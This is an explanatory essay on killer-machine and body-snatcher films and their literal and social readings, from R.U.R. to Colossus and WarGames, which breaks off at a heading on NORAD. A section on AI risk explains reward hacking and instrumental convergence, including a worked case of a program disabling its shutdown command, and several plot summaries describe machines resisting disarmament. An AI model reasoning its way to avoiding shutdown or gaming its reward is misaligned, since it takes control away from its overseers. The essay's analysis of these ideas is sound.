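# Killer machines on screen: warnings about AI or fears about dehumanising systems?

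## Three questions that are often treated as one

The killer machine is a stock figure of science fiction cinema. It is a robot, computer or android that attacks the people who built it to serve them. Well-known examples are HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and the cyborg assassin in *The Terminator* (1984). Critics often discuss these machines together with the emotionless invaders of 1950s cinema, most famously the pod people in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956). Some viewers take the machines as warnings about what real machines might do. Others think both the machines and the invaders represent something in society, such as communism, conformity, the corporation or automated work.

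In many films about killer machines, a company or an army builds a machine to do dull or dangerous work. The machine does the work well, then stops obeying and kills its owners. A viewer can ask what the film means, why it frightened the audience, and whether a real machine could do what the one in the film did.

Each of these questions needs its own evidence. To work out what a film means, a critic looks at the film, what its makers said about it and the period in which they made it. A psychologist studying what audiences fear has to question or test them, and an engineer studying whether machines are dangerous has to examine the machines. Confusion starts when someone answers one question and assumes the others are settled. For example, a critic might show that a robot stands for the factory worker and conclude that nobody needs to worry about robots, or an engineer might show that a machine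 could disobey and conclude that the film was about disobedient machines.

### Two ways to read a machine

In a *literal reading*, the film's machine depicts what real machines might do. In a *social reading*, the machine or the invader stands for something in society. A story is an *allegory* when its characters and events stand for other things in a sustained way. A social reading doesn't require an allegory, since one character or scene may carry a social meaning in a film that is otherwise about a spaceship.

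Many social readings share a target, the *dehumanising system*, meaning an institution or economic order that treats people as interchangeable parts or strips them of feeling and choice. The definition covers both an assembly line that dictates every movement of the worker's hands and a political party that requires its members to think alike. This breadth is one reason critics with opposite politics can claim the same film for their own side.

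### Čapek's cheap workers

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that was published in 1920 and premiered in January 1921. Karel had considered calling his artificial workers "Labori" but found it bookish, and he credited his brother Josef with suggesting "robots" instead. Reference works usually derive the word from the Czech *robota*, which could mean the days of labour that a serf owed to a lord. Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, is more careful, noting that nobody can know what Josef had in mind and that *robota* is clearly related to the new word but not proven to be its source. In any case, Karel had unfree labour in mind. In a book review six months before the play appeared, he described machines as slaves of iron that had made human slaves unnecessary.

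Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), in the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, is set in an island factory that makes robots from an artificial living substance. They are closer to synthetic people than to metal machines. The general manager, Domin, asks a visitor named Helena what sort of worker is best. She suggests one who is honest and hard-working, but he says the best worker is the cheapest. The engineer who designed the robots left out everything that did not help them work. A robot costs 150 dollars, including clothes, and three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. It replaces two and a half workmen. Alquist, the company's builder, objects that every worker in the world will lose his job. Domin agrees, but expects goods to become so plentiful within ten years that poverty disappears.

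Over the next ten years, governments train the robots as soldiers. The robots then seize the weapons, railways, radio stations and ships. In their manifesto, they order robots everywhere to kill all mankind, spare the factories and raw materials, and then go back to work. The 1923 translation departs widely from the Czech and omits one of the two robot leaders, but the order is in the original. Kinyon (1999) quotes the original line in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, and a close translation of it is just as blunt.

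Much in *R.U.R.* supports reading it as social criticism. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, sees the play as a critique of mechanisation and the ways it can dehumanise people, and connects it with the industrial efficiency movement just before the First World War. Alquist, besieged in the factory, blames the shareholders' dividends for the ruin of mankind. Čapek complained that London critics had paid too much attention to the Robots, and said he "was much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. That is strong testimony, though it does not settle which part of society he had in view. The Robots set up an international organisation and address their fellows throughout the world, which makes them look as much like communist revolutionaries as exploited workers. Kinyon compares their leader Radius,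 who wants to be master of people, with Čapek's portrayals of communist leaders.

One of Čapek's own statements also supports the literal reading. Jordan reports that he told the *Saturday Review* in London that the product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands". Klíma, in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, recalls that many people took Čapek's fantastic works as forecasts of dangerous inventions, while others took them as political satire. Klíma thinks both groups missed Čapek's purpose, which was to explain philosophically why the world kept falling into crisis. He blames the urge to remake the world by one grand plan, which he thinks Domin has as strongly as any revolutionary.

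Even the characters disagree about what caused the revolt. Alquist blames profit and progress, while the scientist Dr Gall confesses that, at Helena's request, he secretly changed how some of the robots were made and raised their "irritability". He believes this caused the revolt because the robots are no longer machines and hate everything human. The same scene therefore contains both an economic explanation and an engineering one. Neither is evidence about real machines, because Čapek invented the robots and could have made them obey.

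### Explaining the fear

Some writers go past what the stories mean to why people find them frightening. A common explanation is *displacement*, in which a person moves a fear from its true object to a substitute that is easier to face. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, applies it to people in the AI industry who fear superintelligent machines. In her view they cannot acknowledge the damage that their industry does to society and the environment, and the rogue machine takes its place in their minds. (The claim that fear of AI is at bottom fear of capitalism is a close relative.)

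An article in The Conversation offers a different cause. People think servitude is incompatible with having a mind, so when they hear that engineers are building minds to be servants, they expect the servants to want their freedom. On this account, the fear is about the machines themselves, and it is an inference, possibly a bad one, from a belief about minds.

Both explanations are about people, and only evidence about people could confirm them. Heffernan also draws a conclusion about machines, that rogue ones are not what we need to fear. She supports it by also arguing that the idea of such machines came from fiction, not science. Displacement alone cannot establish the conclusion. A man who cannot face the trouble in his marriage may become terrified that his car's brakes will fail. A therapist might fully explain his terror, but he would still need a mechanic to check the brakes.

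### What AI risk means

*AI risk*, in the sense relevant to the literal reading, is the danger that capable AI systems cause severe harm by acting against human intentions. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, says that systems could pursue flawed objectives, drift from their original goals, seek power, resist shutdown and deceive people. Heffernan quotes this list in order to dispute it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, signed the centre's May 2023 open letter on the risk, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

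The argument begins with *misalignment*, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. This gap can arise without malice, because developers repeatedly score a modern system's behaviour and adjust it towards higher scores, rather than writing out its aims line by line. The system may then learn to pursue whatever earned the score. Suppose a firm rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no dirt. The robot can earn the reward by sweeping or by turning its camera to the wall.

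An owner who noticed the dirty floor could switch the robot off, but the robot might have a reason to prevent this. *Instrumental convergence* is the argument that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources.

1. An agent chooses among actions according to how far each is likely to advance its goal.
2. Most goals take time, and an agent that is off does nothing further for its goal. Staying on therefore helps with almost any goal.
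3. Money, computing power and access to other systems also help with almost any goal.
4. An agent that can foresee a shutdown and prevent it thus has a reason to prevent it, unless something else in its goal outweighs that reason.

A program could disable its own shutdown command without hating anyone or being conscious. Suppose a program has to sort 10,000 archive files by Friday. It estimates a 50% chance that a technician will shut it down for good on Wednesday, when it will have sorted 4,000. If it carries on as normal, the expected total is 7,000 files, the average of 4,000 and 10,000. If it takes the time to disable the shutdown command, it will sort 9,900. A program that picks the option with the higher expected total will disable the command. Because a shutdown would leave 6,000 files unsorted, disabling the command gives the higher total whenever the chance of shutdown is above one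 in sixty. The calculation would be the same if the program were making bolts or writing poems.

The argument depends on each of its conditions. A spreadsheet does not plan, so it will not resist anything. The program above would leave the command alone if its designers had made it count disabling the command as a loss of more than 2,900 files. Much of the debate among AI safety researchers is about whether designers can reliably instil such a preference when they shape a system's aims only by scoring what it does.

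In Čapek's play, by contrast, feeling makes the machines dangerous, and the file-sorting program has none. His ordinary robots resist nothing, apart from rare fits of teeth-gnashing that the managers treat as a mechanical fault and Helena suspects of being a kind of revolt. When Domin orders a robot to take the typist Sulla to the dissecting room, Helena asks Sulla whether she would let them cut her to pieces, and Sulla says she would. The uprising comes after Gall has given some robots a more human temper. A reader can reject Čapek's robots as a forecast because computers cannot hate, but that objection does not affect the argument about AI.

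Harm that people do with AI is a separate matter, and it may turn out to be the larger one. Heffernan's list includes intrusive surveillance, deepfakes, disinformation, breach of copyright and the concentration of wealth and power. In most such cases the system does what its operator wants, and the operator is the problem. Biased data, also on the list, is harder to classify because often nobody wants the bias. *R.U.R.* contains both kinds of harm. The robots are obeying when the company uses them to replace the world's workers and when governments send them to war, but not when they turn on the company.

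### Meaning and danger in one table

A film may or may not express a social fear, and the danger it shows may or may not be real. Films that have nothing to do with AI include examples of all four combinations.

| | The pictured danger is real | The pictured danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The film expresses a social fear** | *The China Syndrome* (1979): a power company puts money before safety at its nuclear plant. Reactors do have accidents. | *Godzilla* (1954): hydrogen bomb tests rouse a giant reptile, which destroys much of Tokyo. No such animal exists. |
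| **The film expresses no particular social fear** | *The Impossible* (2012): a tsunami strikes a family on holiday. Tsunamis kill people. | *Tremors* (1990): giant worms hunt the people of a desert town from underground. No such worms exist. |

Critics could dispute some of the placings, and one might find a social fear even in *Tremors*, but arguments about what a film expresses only move it between rows. Moving it between columns depends on whether its literal danger is possible, which is a question for a nuclear engineer or a zoologist. Twelve days after *The China Syndrome* opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Reading the film as a story about corporate greed could not have ruled out such an accident, and the accident did not make that reading wrong. *Godzilla* shows that a film with an impossible literal danger, a giant reptile, can still express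 fear of a real one, the hydrogen bomb.

*R.U.R.* belongs in the upper row on almost any account. Its column depends on how closely one sticks to the details of Čapek's story. No factory mixes workers in vats, so if that detail counts, the danger is as imaginary as Godzilla. If the story is described more loosely, as one in which people build a capable worker and it acts against them, then whether the danger is real depends on facts about machines that Čapek could not have known. Anyone who takes a killer machine film literally has to say which details matter, and in particular whether the machine must hate its owners or need only disobey them.

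## Invasion of the Body Snatchers and its opposed readings

Don Siegel's *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956) has no killer machine, but it is a good test of the social reading because almost nobody takes its alien seed pods literally. Critics have argued about whether the pods stand for communism, the persecution of suspected communists, or the conformity of corporate and suburban America.

Jack Finney wrote the story as a serial for *Collier's* magazine in late 1954 and published it as a novel, *The Body Snatchers*, the next year. Walter Wanger produced the film for Allied Artists from a script by Daniel Mainwaring, and Siegel shot it in 23 days in March and April 1955.

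The hero, Miles Bennell, is a doctor in the small Californian town of Santa Mira. He comes home from a medical conference to find patients insisting that a relative is an impostor. The relatives look right and remember everything, but they no longer seem to feel anything. The town's psychiatrist, Dan Kauffman, calls it mass hysteria caused by worry about world events. Then Miles's friend Jack finds an unfinished body in his house, and it begins to look like Jack. Giant seed pods are growing copies of the townspeople. Each copy absorbs a person's memories during sleep and takes that person's place.

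Miles and his old girlfriend Becky hide in his office, where they watch the police chief send truckloads of pods to other towns. Kauffman and Jack, now copies, arrive with pods for them. The couple escape and walk through the street pretending to feel nothing, but Becky cries out when a truck nearly hits a dog. In a mine outside town she falls asleep, and when Miles kisses her he realises that she has become a copy. He runs onto the highway and screams at the drivers. Siegel meant the film to end there. In the released version, Miles tells all this to doctors in a hospital, who think he is mad until ambulance men bring in a driver dug out from under a load of pods. A doctor then has the roads blocked and calls the FBI.

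### Communists, witch-hunters or neighbours

Pod people look like the neighbours they replace, work in secret and spread from house to house, which is how many Americans of the time imagined communists. Kennedy quotes two critics on this reading in *They're Here Already!*. Ernesto G. Laura, an Italian, wrote in 1957 that the state of American opinion made it natural to see the pods as the idea of communism, which leaves its victim "outwardly unchanged but transformed within". Robert Cumbow wrote in 1974 that the danger of falling asleep could remind Americans to stay awake to subversion. The film also echoes the anti-communist language of the period. According to *Thought Experiment* (*Asimov's*, 2024), Americans came to speak of communism as a disease that needed a cure. In Santa Mira, the invasion first comes to light as a medical complaint.

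Brianton, in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers and the paranoia of suburbia/communism/ McCarthyism*, argues for the anti-communist reading at length, relying mainly on two scenes. In the first, Kauffman promises Miles and Becky that they will wake up in an "untroubled world" with no need for love, ambition, desire or faith. When Miles asks whether everyone there is the same, Kauffman says yes. Brianton thinks Americans of the late 1950s would have recognised a society without freedom of thought or emotion as a communist one. In the second scene, the townspeople gather in the square for their pods and their orders. The critic Noël Carroll called it the "quintessential Fifties image of socialism", and Brianton describes it as almost a carbon copy of a scene in *Red Nightmare*, an anti-communist film made for the US Department of Defense. *Red Nightmare* came out in 1962, so Siegel cannot have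 copied it, but the resemblance suggests that propagandists a few years later found this kind of scene a natural way to picture communism.

Other critics reverse the roles and read the film as being about McCarthyism, with the pods as the respectable majority and Miles as the suspect. In the early 1950s Senator Joseph McCarthy accused officials and many others of secret communist loyalties, and the Hollywood studios refused to employ people they suspected. In the film, the pods control the police and the telephone exchange. Miles and Becky are safe only while they hide their feelings, and when a single cry gives them away, their neighbours hunt them. Brianton accepts that the film has the atmosphere of a witch-hunt but thinks Kauffman's speech rules this reading out. His objection has some force, because McCarthyism was an angry movement and the pods are never angry. Miles's attempt to telephone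 the FBI for help also fits this reading poorly, because the FBI did much of the work of investigating suspected communists.

The film historian Stuart Samuels, whom Brianton discusses, thinks the pods represent conformity in American life. He sets the film beside popular books of social criticism: David Riesman's *The Lonely Crowd* (1950), William Whyte's *The Organization Man* (1956) and Vance Packard's *The Status Seekers* (1959). Brianton summarises these books as describing a country giving up rugged individualism for the economic security of the group. Only Riesman's book came out before Siegel shot the film, so the other two are evidence of what Americans were worrying about, not of what the film-makers had read.

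Brianton replies that the conformity in the film comes from an invader, so it cannot be a criticism of American society. But while they are hiding in the office, Miles tells Becky that he has seen his own patients let their humanity drain away, slowly and without seeming to mind. He is describing ordinary people before the pods came. This line supports the conformity reading more directly than any other in the film, and the communist reading does not obviously explain it.

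Kennedy, who writes as a socialist, extends the criticism to capitalism. He points to a restaurant where a jukebox has replaced the band, and to small farmers whom the pods have put out of business. He also compares the pods' spread from planet to planet with the search for new markets. The jukebox is weaker evidence than it seems. The owner says he let the musicians go because business was falling off, probably since pod people don't go out to dinner and dance. So in the story the invasion leads to the jukebox replacing the band, but Kennedy's reading requires the invasion to represent what machines and profit were already doing.

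### Sontag's "it"

Susan Sontag was one of the first critics to treat films of this kind as worth serious study. In "The Imagination of Disaster" (*Commentary*, 1965), she discussed American, British and Japanese science fiction films since 1950, including *Body Snatchers*. She thought they were about disaster and had little to do with science. In her view, people of the time lived with two threats, dullness and terror, and fantasy distracted them from the dullness and made the terror familiar enough to bear. The terror came from the concentration camps and the bomb. She wrote that everyone now lived under the threat of "collective incineration and extinction", which could come almost without warning (quoted in Tesoro, 2021, *Marrying the Monster*).

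Sontag also found a fear about the individual mind in the films. The invaders are an "it" and not a "they", because they have no personalities. Some move with mechanical regularity, and those that look human obey a rigid discipline. If they win, they will make everyone on earth live the same way. Their victims do not die in the usual sense. Those taken over keep their bodies and continue their work, and may do it better than before because they are calm and follow every order.

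Sontag believed this fear was historically new. In older stories of possession, appetite or rage overcame people and made them like animals. Now the danger lay in "man's ability to be turned into a machine". This is almost the reverse of *R.U.R.*, where artificial workers become dangerous after they acquire feelings, whereas Sontag's victims lose their feelings and become obedient. She noticed that this condition also had attractions. Kauffman's speech is a good example, since he offers Miles and Becky relief from pain.

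She complained that the films are an "inadequate response" to real danger and found no social criticism in them, even implicit. She argued that people become impersonal because of the conditions they live in, and that the films displace this impersonality onto an alien. The hero then destroys the alien, often with the help of science, and life returns to normal. Audiences can enjoy the destruction without having to think about who builds the bombs. She did not blame only the films, because she saw them as a sample of how poorly most people were facing the same terrors.

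Sontag was describing displacement, but unlike Heffernan she did not use it to play down a danger. She thought the bomb was a real threat and objected that the films made it easier to live with. Her claims about what fantasy does for audiences are untested, since she worked from the films and did not question viewers.

*Body Snatchers* only partly fits Sontag's account. In Siegel's cut nobody comes to the rescue, and Miles's remark about his patients is social criticism by any ordinary standard. The hospital scenes bring the film closer to her pattern by adding the prospect of a rescue. In a 1975 interview that The Mumpsimus quotes in *The End of Sontag & Kael* (2005), Sontag called science fiction "full of authoritarian ideas" and said she hoped to write a better essay about it someday.

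### Whom the film trusts

The critic Peter Biskind read the politics of these films through their characters. In *Seeing Is Believing* (1983), he argued that all films carry messages, even westerns and science fiction films that seem apolitical. He divided Hollywood's films of the 1950s into a political centre and its radical opponents. In centrist films, the community and its authorities prove basically sound. Corporate-liberal centrist films favour experts and persuasion, while conservative ones favour soldiers, policemen and force. In radical films, whether of the left or the right, the community is the danger and the hero has to stand against it.

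In *12 Angry Men*, Henry Fonda plays a juror who disagrees with the other eleven. According to *Peter Biskind probes the mental currents of the '50s through its films* in the Christian Science Monitor, Biskind calls the film centrist because Fonda wins the others over and does not merely prove them wrong. In Siegel's cut of *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, Miles wins nobody over, and the psychiatrist, the police and the neighbours are all against him, so by Biskind's test that version is radical. The hospital scenes make the film more centrist, because a psychiatrist finally listens and the government acts.

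The test does not show whether the film is radical from the left or from the right, because a conservative could enjoy its suspicious portrayal of psychiatrists and planners, and a socialist its similar portrayal of policemen and respectable neighbours. Rosenbaum also found the labels hard to follow, warning in *Review of Peter Biskind’s SEEING IS BELIEVING* that a reader who dipped into the book would be bewildered to find both *High Noon* and *The Blob* among the radical films. Still, a critic can work out which people a film presents as trustworthy by watching it closely, which is easier than deciding what a seed pod represents.

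In *Rational Fears* (1996), the British film scholar Mark Jancovich argues, against other critics, that the invaders of 1950s horror stand for rationalised American management more than for the Soviet Union. Rationalisation here means reorganising work and social life on technical principles, so that experts give the orders and everyone else performs a function. Jancovich does not deny that some of the aliens resemble communists, but he argues that the stories present Soviet regimentation as the logical end of changes already under way in the United States.

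*Body Snatchers* suits this argument well. The pods' spokesman is a psychiatrist, whose job is to help people adjust. He says nothing about property, class or a foreign power, and presents the takeover as a cure for distress. The work in the town square, with its trucks, destinations and man in charge of distribution, looks as much like a delivery business as a revolution. But Americans also thought of the Soviet Union as a place of planners and identical citizens, and Carroll saw socialism in that same square. Jancovich can accept this, because in his view the two fears had merged. That makes his reading hard to refute, but also hard to support over the communist reading. Miles's remark about his patients is one of the few scenes that could do so.

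### What the makers said, and when

A critic who wants to know what the film-makers intended can consult their own statements. Most of them come from long after 1955.

| Date | Who | What they said or did | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Wanger | Tried to obtain a quotation from Winston Churchill as a preface, and wrote an opening speech for Orson Welles | Production papers |
| By 1975 | Siegel | Said the studio "nearly ruined" the film with its added opening and ending | Interview in Alan Lovell's book on Siegel |
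| 1980, according to Kennedy | Siegel | Called the reference to McCarthy and totalitarianism "inescapable", but said he had tried not to emphasise it | Interview |
| By 1981 | Finney | Said his story had no meaning beyond entertainment | Letter printed in Stephen King's *Danse Macabre* |
| 1993 | Siegel | Said he and Wanger had both opposed the hospital scenes | Autobiography |
| 1998 | Kevin McCarthy, who played Miles | Said he knew of no intended political allegory | Interview on the DVD |
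| 2008 | Walter Mirisch, an Allied Artists executive | Said none of the makers saw it as anything but a thriller | Autobiography |

Mirisch's denial is the most sweeping and probably the least reliable. He published it more than fifty years after the shoot, and he was speaking for Wanger, Siegel, Mainwaring and Finney as well as himself. Siegel contradicts him. The Take's *Was "Invasion of the Body Snatchers" Intended as Political Allegory?* quotes Siegel as saying that he thought "the world is populated by pods" and wanted to show them. By pods he meant people with no feeling for culture, pain or sorrow. This supports the conformity reading more than the other two. Siegel also acknowledged the political reference, but said films were mainly for entertainment and he did not want to preach.

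Some accounts say Siegel was among those who denied the film had any political meaning. The Los Angeles Times, in *A Second Look*, reports that he, Wanger and Kevin McCarthy all said they had never thought of it as a political parable. Siegel could have said this and still meant the film as a comment on unfeeling people. He may also have described his intentions differently at different times.

Finney's testimony is good evidence about his novel. In the letter, he said the thought of writing a whole book to say that people should not all be alike made him laugh. He also said it amused him when people connected with the film claimed to have had a message in mind. Such claims are hard to reconcile with Mirisch's memory of a crew with no message. The interviewer on the 1998 DVD reported a similar denial from Finney, but only second-hand.

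Finney's denial applies less well to the film, because Mainwaring changed the story. In the novel, Miles and Becky set fire to some of the pods, and the invaders decide the planet is too hostile and leave. The film-makers removed that victory and had Miles lose Becky. Mainwaring was on the left, but accounts of his career differ. The Los Angeles Times says the studios blacklisted him at one point, while Kennedy reports that he was either a victim of the blacklist or a front, someone who put his name to the work of banned writers. Richard Collins, a former communist who contributed to the script without credit, had been blacklisted and later named others. Given these backgrounds, the writers are unlikely to have meant the script as a warning against communists. They may not have meant it as an attack on McCarthy either, since left-wing writers also write thrillers for money.

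Wanger's search for a preface is the only item in the table from the time of production. He evidently thought the film was more than a thriller, since he wanted Churchill's words to open a story about seed pods. But Churchill was famous for opposing both Hitler and Soviet communism, so the choice of speaker is weak evidence of Wanger's target.

The filmmakers' later recollections deserve some caution even on simpler questions. In memoranda from 1955, Wanger described the first previews, at the end of June and the start of July, as successful. Siegel and Mainwaring later recalled that audiences could not follow the film and laughed in the wrong places. Since the filmmakers disagreed about how the previews went, their later accounts of what they were thinking during the shoot are weak evidence on their own.

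### The call to the FBI

The hospital scenes change how the authorities behave. Danny Peary argued in *Cult Movies* (1981) that the scenes turned an anti-McCarthyite film into an anti-communist one. In the version Siegel first shot, the police belong to the enemy and nobody believes the hero. In the released version, an honest doctor calls J. Edgar Hoover's FBI, and the audience can expect it to deal with the invasion.

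Siegel shot these scenes on 16 September 1955, about a month after another preview had gone badly. Brianton says Wanger insisted on the softer ending. In his autobiography, Siegel says Wanger was "very much against this" but begged him to shoot the scenes to protect the film. Both accounts could be partly true if Wanger asked for the scenes only because Allied Artists demanded them. According to the Los Angeles Times, the studio wanted the change because the original ending was too bleak, which is a commercial rather than a political motive.

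Peary's contrast is also too sharp. Miles already trusts the FBI enough to try to reach it in the part of the film that Siegel wanted to keep, but he fails because the pods control the telephone exchange. The new scenes let his call get through, so they make the film more hopeful without changing whose side the FBI is on.

Critics who dislike the hospital scenes often treat Siegel's cut as the real film. That is reasonable when the question is what Siegel intended, but an account of what the film meant to audiences in 1956 has to include the scenes, because those audiences saw them.

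### One plot in four settings

Film-makers have adapted Finney's novel three more times. In each version people change overnight into emotionless doubles, and a mental health professional deals with the first worried relatives. The setting and the institution under suspicion differ from film to film.

Philip Kaufman's 1978 version moves the story to San Francisco. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, this shifts the emphasis from politics to sociology, because it is hard at the best of times to tell who is a pod in a big city. Leonard Nimoy plays a psychiatrist and self-help guru full of soothing platitudes, and the viewer cannot tell exactly when he becomes a pod. The enemy is closer to fashionable therapy than to the Communist Party or Senator McCarthy. The last scene reveals that the hero, played by Donald Sutherland, has become a pod.

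Abel Ferrara's *Body Snatchers* (1993) is set on an American military base and refers to the recent war against Iraq. The Los Angeles Times describes its main character, a teenage girl, as struggling against adult conformity. Soldiers already dress alike and obey orders, so the invaders can easily hide among them. Some viewers in 1956 saw the invasion as foreign regimentation, but in Ferrara's film it resembles ordinary life in the US Army.

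*The Invasion* (2007), with Nicole Kidman as a psychiatrist, moves the story to Washington and replaces the pods with an alien virus. As the infection spreads, news reports show wars ending, so Kauffman's bargain now includes world peace. The Los Angeles Times calls this the weakest of the four films and complains about its gratuitous references to post-9/11 world politics. Its critic says that by then the mere presence of pod people was taken as a sign of topical relevance.

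The four films resemble an experiment in which the plot stays roughly constant and the surroundings vary. Critics name a different target when the surroundings change, so the plot cannot determine the target. It supplies a general fear that familiar people will stop being themselves. But the later directors knew how critics had read the first film and could build their versions around those readings. The remakes therefore show what the story can be made to express, but not what Siegel and Mainwaring meant by it in 1955.

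### When the scenes fit every reading

Critics have proposed several more targets. *Mapping Post-War Anxieties onto Space* argues that the fear is about changes at home, namely women's shifting roles and the growing presence of race as an issue in American society. Kennedy reports that the documentary *Queer for Fear* treats the pods as a straight society that forces gay people to hide. All of these critics can find scenes that match, because a story about outwardly normal people who demand sameness will fit almost any group that pressures its members.

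A scene that fits one reading supports it over another only if the scene would be less likely to appear in a film with the other meaning. Suppose a critic begins with even odds between the communist and conformity readings. If emotionless neighbours are 90% likely to appear in either kind of film, they leave the odds even, and so would ten more scenes of the same kind. A long list of parallels may therefore prove very little. Now suppose an archivist finds a letter from 1955 that Mainwaring would have been four times as likely to write if he had conformity in mind rather than communism. The odds become four to one in favour of conformity, a probability of 80%. These numbers are invented, and a film can have both meanings at once.

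By this standard, few details in *Body Snatchers* are strong evidence. Miles's remark about his patients and Siegel's description of the world as full of pods both support reading the film as being about conformity. Mainwaring's politics count against an intended warning about communists. Miles's faith in the FBI is weaker evidence against an intended attack on McCarthyism, because in 1955 a frightened character in a thriller would naturally call the FBI. None of the makers quoted here named communism as the target, although Siegel's word "totalitarianism" could include it. It is therefore most likely that they wanted to frighten people with a loss of feeling they saw around them, and that at least one of them knew audiences would think of McCarthy.

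Critics mostly ignored the film in 1956, so reviews offer little evidence of how audiences took it. Nobody seems to have asked ordinary viewers either, so it is unclear whether they noticed its politics. Exhibitors promoted it as a horror film, and many cinemas displayed papier-mâché pods in the lobby beside cut-outs of Miles and Becky running from a crowd. At least one critic was soon reading it as a film about communism, as Laura's 1957 article shows.

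In a book on science fiction cinema in 1950s Britain, Matthew Jones argues that British audiences were unlikely to share the readings that historians have attributed to American audiences. The traitors in British newspapers were defectors from the Establishment, and people who had lived through the Blitz brought memories of bombing to films about atomic destruction. Laura may be right about what Americans feared in 1957, but a British viewer could have associated the pods with different people.

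## Films about machines in charge of weapons

Critics could argue only about what the pods in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* stood for, because the pods have no real counterpart. But during the Cold War, both the United States and the Soviet Union relied on computers to watch for a nuclear attack. The American computers served NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command. When a film puts a machine in charge of weapons, critics can still ask what the machine stands for, but anyone can also look up what happened when the real warning systems failed.

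### Five machines and their orders

| Film | Who gives the machine its power | What it is for | Why it kills or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) | A league of planets, which has put robots such as Gort in permanent charge of keeping the peace | Destroying any aggressor | It carries out its orders, and earth will be next if it takes its wars into space |
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | The Soviet leadership | Setting off bombs that will poison the whole earth if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm the device | A mad American general sends bombers, and one gets through |
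| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | The US president, on the advice of its designer | Controlling the nuclear arsenal so as to prevent war | It decides that preventing war means ruling mankind, and kills to enforce obedience |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Defence officials who no longer trust missile crews to launch | Planning and fighting a nuclear war | A teenager starts what he thinks is a game, and it plays to win |
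| *The Terminator* (1984) | The US military | Running the defence network | It comes to see all people as a threat |

The computer in *WarGames* nearly starts a nuclear war without being hostile to anyone. In the opening scene, an officer in a missile silo refuses to turn his key after receiving what he believes is a real launch order. The order was a test, and more than a fifth of the crews failed it, so officials replace the crews with a computer. David, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, breaks into the computer by telephone and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer then displays a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's screens. Even after the staff realise that the attack is fake, the computer keeps searching for the codes that would let it fire real missiles. David stops it by making it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games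 have no winner.

Colossus fits the argument from instrumental convergence more closely. It soon discovers a Soviet machine like itself and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other country, and the governments give in. Later, engineers secretly try to disable the warheads, and Colossus explodes two missiles in their silos as punishment. It then tells the world that it was built to prevent war and has done so. It never abandons the goal its makers gave it, and it resists disarmament because it couldn't enforce the peace without the missiles.

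Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, gets much less explanation. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says in a few lines that it became intelligent and decided to exterminate everyone, including the side that built it. Only the sequel, released seven years later in 1991, gives Skynet a motive an engineer could recognise, by adding that its operators had tried to switch it off.

### Gort, deterrence and the rival state

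In *Dystopia and Apocalypse*, Feenberg reads Gort as expressing a wish of the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Many of them hoped for international control of the weapon. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, endorsed the view that there could be no permanent peace without world government. In the film, Gort's companion Klaatu gives up on the politicians and takes his message to an assembly of scientists and writers. He also stops engines all over the earth, which Feenberg compares with the demonstration that many scientists had recommended instead of bombing Japan.

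This reading is well supported because it explains how the film-makers changed their source, Harry Bates's story "Farewell to the Master" (1940). In the story, a visitor asks the robot to take a message to its master, and the robot replies, "I am the master." The film, made six years after Hiroshima, added the league of planets and the ultimatum about weapons.

Klaatu's last speech can also be taken at face value. He says his people have given the robots absolute power to punish aggression and cannot take it back. Feenberg finds something ominous in the story, and the plot gives him reason to. After soldiers shoot Klaatu, Gort kills two guards, and he stops only because a woman remembers three words that Klaatu taught her. (Feenberg says that Klaatu leaves Gort behind on earth, but in the film they depart together.)

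*Dr. Strangelove* satirises nuclear deterrence. *Disaster, Dystopia, and Exploration* (Chayt, 2014) argues that this was typical of 1960s disaster films, which questioned the spread of nuclear weapons rather than warning of alien intruders. This counts against reading the machine as a symbol of the rival state. Kubrick's doomsday machine is Soviet, but the ambassador explains that his government built it after hearing that the Americans were working on one. Colossus is American and promptly allies itself with its Soviet counterpart. The assassin in *The Terminator* fits the rival-state reading better, since he passes for human and feels no pity, much like a pod person. But Reese says that Skynet stopped distinguishing between the two sides.

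Grasso (2016), in *Falken's Maze*, reads *WarGames* as an expression of American anxiety about both Ronald Reagan's escalation of the Cold War and the old guard in the Kremlin. The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* describes the film as being, at its core, about hacking. The film's first scene also supports reading the computer as a stand-in for the military bureaucracy, since the officials want crews who will act like machines and install a machine when they can't get them.

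The allegorical and literal readings are hard to separate when a film is about deterrence. A government deters an attack by convincing its enemy that retaliation will follow. A person might hesitate to kill millions after the war is lost, and the enemy might count on that, so the government has a reason to hand the decision to a machine that will not hesitate. Kubrick's machine is both a joke about deterrence and a fair account of where this reasoning leads.

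*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leadership. If the system lost contact with the leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. The commentary compares Perimeter to Kubrick's machine. A large difference is that Perimeter needed officers to act, although Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the order depended on so few people and so much automation. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret. Dr Strangelove complains about the same secrecy in the film, because a threat can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

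### What went wrong at NORAD

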